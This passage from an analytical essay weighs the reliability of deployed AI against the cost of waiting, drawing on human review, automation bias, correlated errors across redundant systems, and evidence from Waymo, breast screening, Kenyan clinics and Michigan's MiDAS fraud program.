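Competition between suppliers made Anthropic's refusal less effective. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI agreed to a deal with the department on the day Trump announced the ban. Yet OpenAI now says that its contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI can enforce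 those terms, the department still faces much the same restriction after losing a supplier. Amodei doubted that it could, and reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though as the head of a competing company he was not a neutral judge.

### Drafting safety rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation has no military rival, but it has set itself a similar deadline. In January 2026, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's rules help prevent plane crashes, gas pipeline explosions and derailments of trains carrying toxic chemicals. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes of that time. According to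 notes of the meeting, he told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough".

At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He had Gemini generate a proposed rule on a topic from the audience, but one employee recalled that the result lacked the text that would go into the federal code. Three people said the presenter was not very concerned about invented content, because staff would check the drafts. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

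The department went ahead anyway. By the time of ProPublica's report, it had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished FAA rule, according to an employee briefed on it.

Department lawyers, the White House and usually the public can read a draft regulation before it takes effect, so a draft written in 20 minutes may be a sensible place to start. But Zerzan's remark was also about the final rule. A mistake there affects every aircraft or pipeline the rule covers, and may go unnoticed until an accident. In this way a rule is much like the specification of a control system, and faulty specifications caused many of the incidents in the HSE study. The department also has fewer people to catch mistakes, with a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office.

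In the shared-loss model, the department bears almost none of the loss. It saves months of work on each rule, but a bad rule harms passengers and people who live near pipelines. The department may also gain prestige. Zerzan called it the "point of the spear", and one senior administration official dismissed such claims as marketing by agencies that want to look like leaders in AI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

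Competition also affects the companies that build AI. In the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic weakened a safety commitment. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

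The strongest team in the race model behaves similarly when everyone's capability is public, taking full precautions only if its lead is wide enough. The model only partly supports the usual defence, that a careful company which pauses alone lets a careless one win. In the table's first row, where two teams have a 50% chance of disaster, pausing alone is bad for the team that does it but slightly better for everyone else. If one team took every precaution and the other changed nothing, the careful team would win only one race in eight and its expected payoff would halve, but the chance of disaster would fall to 44%.

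The defence is stronger if a leading company can do things the model leaves out, such as developing safety methods that others copy or persuading governments to regulate. It is weaker if rivals respond to a broken promise by abandoning their own promises.

### The case for speed

Hegseth's claim that delay is the greater risk could be true for some uses. If waiting causes a loss D for each use that the institution forgoes, it should accept any failure rate below

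(B + D) / (s × L)

If an army takes hours to find targets and its opponent takes minutes, it will lose soldiers it could have saved. D is then very large, and a system that would be unacceptable in peacetime may be worth using. This is much harder to argue for nuclear warning and command, where a false alarm could do more harm than almost any delay.

New models are often more capable than the ones they replace, and more reliable in some ways, so a department that spends a year testing a model may end up with one that is less reliable than the newest model available. But each replacement makes the evidence about the old model less useful. Deploying a new model within 30 days makes sense if failures are easy to correct, but it is hard to justify if the model has to be right 99.999% of the time.

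Institutions do not bear all the consequences of their decisions, which can make them too slow as well as sometimes too fast. An official who approves a system that kills someone may lose their job, but nobody blames an official whose caution led to deaths that a better system would have prevented. A rule that takes years to write leaves people exposed to the danger in the meantime. This is a good argument for Zerzan's deadline, provided the faster rules are sound.

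In military competition, the value of speed depends heavily on how rivals respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not be in a country's own interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race too. It rejects the belief that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. If the paper is right, part of D comes from the country's own haste, and a strategy that treats D as fixed will overestimate the value of speed. The argument is weaker for a country already at war, whose opponent will use whatever it has.

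### Does safety slow adoption anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think worries about hasty adoption are often exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish how fast researchers improve AI from how fast institutions adopt it. They argue that where mistakes have grave consequences, safety concerns slow adoption, which can trail the technology by decades. They point out that most systems for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, still use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

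In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator outside the company can refuse approval and does not share in the company's gains from getting it.

Hospitals fit this pattern less well. Hundreds of them adopted Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan test exposed its weaknesses. Doctors still made the decisions, which limited the severity of each failure, but safety concerns did little to slow adoption.

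Legal procedure is the main limit on how much AI speeds up rulemaking at the Department of Transportation. Gemini can draft a rule in minutes, but the rule still has to pass through review. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this as evidence for their view, since they are concerned with how long a technology takes to change what an institution does. It would be evidence against their view if reviewers started to approve drafts as fast as Gemini produced them.

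The Pentagon's use of AI shows how much Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on who controls the limits, though it is not a fair test of that argument because they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. A supplier's concern about reliability did hold back one use, autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon responded by replacing the supplier. The Pentagon also writes many of its own testing rules and has given a board the power to waive them.

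Evidence about whole sectors can mislead in either direction. A hospital's quick adoption of AI for writing letters does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because letters are ordinary work even in a hospital. Slow adoption on average also does not rule out a few reckless cases. If 1,000 power companies consider a reactor shutdown model and 99% wait for better evidence, ten will still be running reactors with it.

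## Can human review or backup systems make up for an unreliable AI?

An organisation can use an AI system that fails too often if something else catches the failures before they do harm. A person might check each output, or a second system might run alongside the first. If the AI fails in a share f of uses and the check catches a share c of those failures, then

remaining failure rate = f × (1 − c)

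Suppose an AI model fails in 1% of reactor emergencies and an operator catches nine of every ten failures. One emergency in 1,000 then goes unhandled, a tenfold improvement. To raise reliability from 99% to 99.999%, the operator would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 failures. This calculation also assumes that the operator catches a fixed share of failures, but people may catch a smaller share as failures become rarer.

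### Why people miss rare failures

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can affect even a reviewer who was sceptical when the organisation bought the system, because months of correct outputs make checking seem like a waste of time. Someone who reads 100 outputs each working day will see about one mistake a day if the system is 99% reliable (two nines), but only about one every four years if it is 99.999% reliable (five nines).

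Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's remaining work harder. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does little to help, since people can write down figures without noticing what they are.

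An operator who notices a failure may no longer be able to deal with it. Skills fade without practice, and operators usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, which takes more skill than running it normally. They also lack context, and have no time to get it if they must take over within seconds. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

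Bainbridge's most serious objection was that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

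### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains reviewers' loss of attention as a reasonable response to a good system. In a simplified version of his model, checking an output costs a reviewer $5 of effort and missing a mistake costs them $100, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the AI is wrong 6% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and, assuming perfect checks, no mistakes get through. If it is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and every mistake gets through.

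He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. Their instructions stated roughly how accurate the AI was, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period:

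| AI's accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

This experiment is only weak evidence that a worse AI can lead to better decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The worse AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also notes that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage, so it is unclear what the recruiters were responding to. The difference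 in time is much stronger evidence that people pay less attention to a better system.

If both systems were exactly as accurate as stated, the averages suggest that recruiters corrected roughly 95% of the worse AI's mistakes but about half of the better one's. They also overrode about 31% of the worse AI's correct recommendations and 22% of the better one's, which cancelled most of the benefit of these corrections. Collins notes that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own.

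Adding a reviewer can make a system safer even if it makes the system less accurate overall. If a recruiter wrongly overrides the AI, the company wastes an interview or misses a candidate, and these two errors matter about equally. If a reactor operator wrongly overrides a decision to keep running, the result is an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but much better than a meltdown. For the reactor, the share of dangerous mistakes that reviewers catch matters more than overall accuracy, and reviewers caught a much smaller share with the better AI.

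### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Two studies tested whether working with AI erodes doctors' skill at colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only for some examinations. In the three months before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% across 648 examinations done without AI.

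That is a large fall for such experienced doctors, but the centres did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, other trends over time or changes in the mix of patients could also explain it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

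A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

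| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before they had it. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for experienced doctors is more informative. Their odds of a detection were 0.93 times as high as before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but a loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, is unlikely.

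Both results may be right. The Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly those. The AI also gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable benefit while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm that deskilling is real.

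### Michigan's fraud findings with and without investigators

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a later review of 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

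These rates come from the agency's own review. The state's Auditor General used a different measure and reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation cases before them, according to FOX 17 (2016). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

The two percentages may understate how many mistakes the investigators caught, because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty and so left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations were false in both groups, and investigators upheld all 15 true ones. To bring the share of false findings down to 44%, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people, or 86%. This is only an illustration, because the program probably referred different kinds of cases from those it decided alone. Even if investigators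 did this well, almost half of the people penalised after a human review had not committed fraud.

Many of the remaining mistakes came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that this was the reason for 72% of its reversals. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who accepted the averaged figure would wrongly confirm the program's finding, however carefully they checked it.

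### When two systems fail together

Redundancy means having more than one system do the same job, so that one can succeed when another fails. If two systems each fail in 1% of uses and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of uses (1% × 1%), or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures have a common cause, such as a faulty sensor that feeds both. Engineers often write this share as β. With p as the failure rate of each system,

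joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with the common cause, and the second covers the times when both systems happen to fail separately:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

The two systems therefore fail together about once in 925 uses, more than ten times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a third system exposed to the same cause would barely help, since all three would still fail together about once in 1,000 uses. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 1% would help much more, since two systems would then fail together only about once in 5,000 uses.

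Voting among several AI systems would be extremely effective if their errors had no common causes. If three independent models each err 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five such models, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases, which makes the group about 99.999% reliable. Each further pair of models would make errors about 30 times rarer.

Computer scientists use repetition in the same way to get dependable results from randomised algorithms and noisy communication lines. Error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, whereas training larger neural networks has so far reduced errors far more slowly. Organisations also rely partly on this principle, because individually unreliable colleagues catch much of what the others miss.

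But if 10% of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all five, the majority is wrong about once in 990 cases, however good the voting system is. Running one model several times and voting on the results has the same weakness. Voting can correct the letter-drafting system that fails at random, but not the one that fails on every table, because every run will fail on the same tables.

### Independently written programs

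In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated test cases.

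Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed together. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in difficult parts of the problem without seeing each other's work.

Programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are so hard that each of two programs fails on half of them, and neither fails on anything else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in 40,000. But if their failures are independent only within the hard group, both fail on a quarter of that group, which is one input in 400.

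Redundancy still helped in the experiment. An average version failed on about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Pairing therefore cut failures by a factor of around 50, which would satisfy many users, but it would have cut them by a factor of more than 1,000 if the versions had failed independently.

### Language models that make the same mistake

Different language models have more in common than those students' programs did, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. A company that uses the two best models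 as backups for each other may therefore have chosen a pair that tends to fail together.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test it used. On seven of the 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine. The models may therefore have agreed on correct answers that the answer key marked wrong.

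A more recent test shows that shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one.

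A majority vote can do worse than the best model even when the models don't share mistakes, because it also counts the weaker models. But if errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time by majority vote. Correlated errors also matter when a developer uses one language model to check another. The checker is most likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself, and the two models' agreement may then give the user more confidence than either deserves.

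### Conditions for review and redundancy to work

Programmers already rely on review to make imperfect AI useful. Many use coding assistants that often make mistakes, then read the code, run automated tests and ask a colleague to look at it. Running a test is usually much easier than writing the program, and a test can expose a mistake that neither the assistant nor the programmer noticed. Mistakes are also common enough to keep programmers suspicious, and they can often withdraw a faulty update. But if the same model writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both, so the tests may miss the error.

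An emergency shutdown offers few of these advantages, because failures are rare and the operator has little time. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. She thought an operator could take over if the process could be left alone for several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

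Redundancy is also much easier if there is a safe action that any of the systems can take. Suppose two independent systems each miss 1% of real emergencies and each raise a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. If either one can shut down a reactor, the pair misses one emergency in 10,000 but raises false alarms in about 2% of normal cases. A power company might accept that. A missile-warning centre has no equivalent safe action, since a false alarm could start a war. If it requires both systems to agree, false alarms fall to one in 10,000 normal cases, but it misses about 2% of real attacks. A majority vote of three such systems would reduce both error rates to about one in 3,400, if their errors are independent.

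Backups are more likely to be independent if they use different information as well as different software. A second language model that reads the same faulty gauge as the first will get the same wrong reading, while a circuit that measures the temperature directly may not. The same applies to people. An investigator in Michigan who obtained weekly wage records could have caught the averaging error, but one who looked at the same quarterly average would probably have repeated it.

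Reviewers need practice on failures they would otherwise almost never meet. Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control in each shift or, where that is impossible, training on simulators. She warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airport security services avoid this loss of trust by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and telling the screener immediately afterwards. Planted mistakes also let an organisation measure how well its reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches 300 out of 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1% of mistakes of that kind. The test does not show how well reviewers would catch kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

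An organisation also has to test the combination, because separate tests of its parts reveal little about how often they fail together. A power company could test two systems on 300 cases each, see no failures, and conclude that neither fails more than 1% of the time. It could then multiply the two rates and claim that both fail together at most once in 10,000 cases. Without good evidence that the failures are independent, it would need 30,000 cases in which at least one of the two systems worked to support that claim. The hypothetical fleet of 400 reactors would take 750 years to have that many real emergencies, and simulated emergencies have the same gaps here as in tests of a single system.

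## When is using an imperfect system better than waiting?

Waiting for a better AI system can also cost lives. Suppose radiologists miss 25 of every 100 breast cancers, and radiologists who use an AI system miss 20. A hospital that holds out for a system that misses only one will miss five more cancers in every 100 for as long as it waits. To decide whether to use the system, the hospital has to compare it with what its doctors do now:

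cost of waiting = (yearly harm now − yearly harm with the system) × years of delay

A system with a positive net benefit is worth using even if it's far from perfect. Frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, but they had killed about 320 people by the start of 2009. Early designs could kill people sitting in the wrong position, and manufacturers improved them after they were in use.

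### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, examines how many people would die while regulators waited for better self-driving cars. It compares three policies that would allow sales once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves ran these policies through 500 scenarios that varied how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars get safer.

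Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any scenario, and in some it cost more than half a million. In the short term, the 10% policy came out ahead in nearly all scenarios, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

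| | On sale when 10% safer | On sale when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version of the calculation shows where these lives come from:

lives saved in a year = deaths without self-driving cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

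About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars drove 10% of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 370 lives a year. If they drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. The early cars therefore matter mainly because they lead to safer, more widely used ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when many people use them. Kalra and Groves accept that waiting would lead to few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but they consider this implausible. RAND also says that the underlying model only calculates what follows from its user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

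Another part of the result nearly follows from the assumptions, because all three policies admit only cars that are already safer than the average driver. It would be surprising if keeping those cars off the road saved lives. A real regulator can't be sure that a car is safer than the average driver. If the cars that drive 10% of miles turn out to be 10% more dangerous than people, they will cause 370 more deaths a year, and detecting so small a difference takes billions of miles of driving. Kalra herself said there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety.

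She also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, so she thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND paid for the research from donations and its own income. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, but RAND says neither he nor the company influenced the report.

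### How high the human baseline is

Human drivers are hard to beat. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only about one decision in 10 billion leads to a death, which is ten nines of reliability. The figure of 100 is a guess, but even one decision per mile would give eight nines. Other skilled work can be very reliable too. Cosmetic surgery, for instance, kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients.

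In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that self-driving cars would soon match this. Google started its project in 2009, and 13 years later it still did not operate on a large scale. That project became Waymo, which now has far better evidence than any other AI system that has replaced people in a dangerous job.

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They used 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel, and compared the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, for eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

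Waymo applies the same method to newer data and reports results for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its percentages and rates imply roughly these numbers of crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 |
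| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even if Waymo's true average for this distance were nine, the top of the 95% confidence interval, it would still be about 85% below the human figure. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

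The comparison has other limits. It covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities without much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that classifies it that way, so some recent ones may be missing. But it does not adjust the human figure for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

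An independent study found a smaller advantage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars drove few miles, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

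These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, which they put at 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. If they had counted twice as many, the overall reduction would still be 36%, but in San Francisco a count 50% higher would eliminate nearly all of the reduction. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only crashes with injuries.

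### Why "self-driving" has no single failure rate

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe another company's cars are. Self-driving companies have to report crashes to the US regulator but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

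Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a much weaker system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed only six of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Crash rates in simulation and on a track are not directly comparable with those on public roads, but no plausible correction would bring the system's rate close to Waymo's.

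Both are Level 4 systems on the industry's scale, meaning they are designed to drive without human supervision under certain conditions. The level describes who is supposed to be driving, not how often the car crashes. Level 2 systems, which anyone can buy, require a person to watch the road at all times, and that person tends to lose concentration, much as plant operators do.

Waymo's record also bears on Kalra and Groves's main assumption. Its cars became much safer than human drivers before they were widely used, since their 271 million miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Their injury crash rate was already 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, and is 82% below it now, though expansion into new cities may hide some improvement. This is close to the condition that RAND considered implausible, and it suggests that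 regulators could have required cars to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers, with less harm from the delay than the scenarios implied. It also means that further delay does a lot of harm where Waymo has already proved itself.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

Imperfect AI can help sooner in work where people are less reliable, such as radiology. The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one with a commercial AI system, which marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each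 of the others (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is about 82 cancers versus 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial was designed only to show that the AI procedure was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did.

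Ordinary breast cancer screening found 73.8% of cancers. Screening with AI found a significantly higher share and correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women, 98.5%, according to epocrates. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Since ordinary screening misses about a quarter of cancers, an AI system can improve on it while being far less reliable than a driver.

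The Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of regional cancer centres funded the study, so Gommers and colleagues did not depend on the AI's manufacturer for funding. Their results do not show whether fewer women will die, and they come from one AI system in one country. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the results provide little evidence of what would happen if the AI cleared women alone.

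### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's language models. It checks what a clinician types into a patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* notes that OpenAI funded the study and that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

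A stricter trial measured whether patients got better and found no clear benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

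The tool did improve the clinicians' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often when the clinician had AI. They examined 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of these cases and followed it only partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, so better use of the tool might have helped more patients.

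No serious harm was traced to the AI among about 4,700 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. The trial also lasted only three months, in a single chain that already audited its clinicians' work, and three of the authors work for Penda. But the language model cost only about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. A clinic risks little by using such a tool and watching the results, provided its clinicians can still recognise bad advice.

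### Better than which human?

Engineers say a self-driving car has a "positive risk balance" if it is safer than a human driver, with safety usually measured by deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that the comparison should also cover injuries, local conditions and whether pedestrians or cyclists face more risk than before. It adds that the comparison could include only unimpaired human drivers.

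Using the average driver as the benchmark matters a great deal when a car is only slightly safer than that average, which includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. If a careful driver has half the average crash rate, a car that is 10% safer than average will crash 1.8 times as often as that driver. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) similarly criticizes the human benchmark in its title. The objection is weak against Waymo, since drivers with half the average crash rate would still have had about 29 serious crashes over the distance in which Waymo's cars had three.

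Before releasing new software, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough separately from whether they beat human drivers, and it does not claim that the second establishes the first. It bases the decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### When a lower error rate means more deaths

Because one fault can affect every copy of an AI system, the system can make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm.

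Suppose a country's hospitals write 10 million prescriptions a year. Doctors get the dose wrong in 1% of them, and one wrong dose in 1,000 kills the patient. An AI system normally gets only 0.2% wrong, with the same severity. But every year there is a 1% chance that an update gives 100,000 patients a dose so wrong that one in ten of them dies. The expected numbers per year are:

| | Doctors | AI system |
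|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in ordinary use | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths from these | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong doses from a bad update | 0 | 1,000 |
| Deaths from these | 0 | 100 |
| All wrong doses | 100,000 | 21,000 |
| All deaths | 100 | 120 |

The AI system makes about a fifth as many errors as the doctors, yet on average it kills more people. This probably wouldn't show in its record, because there is a 90% chance that it would go ten years without a bad update. During that time it would appear to save 80 lives a year.

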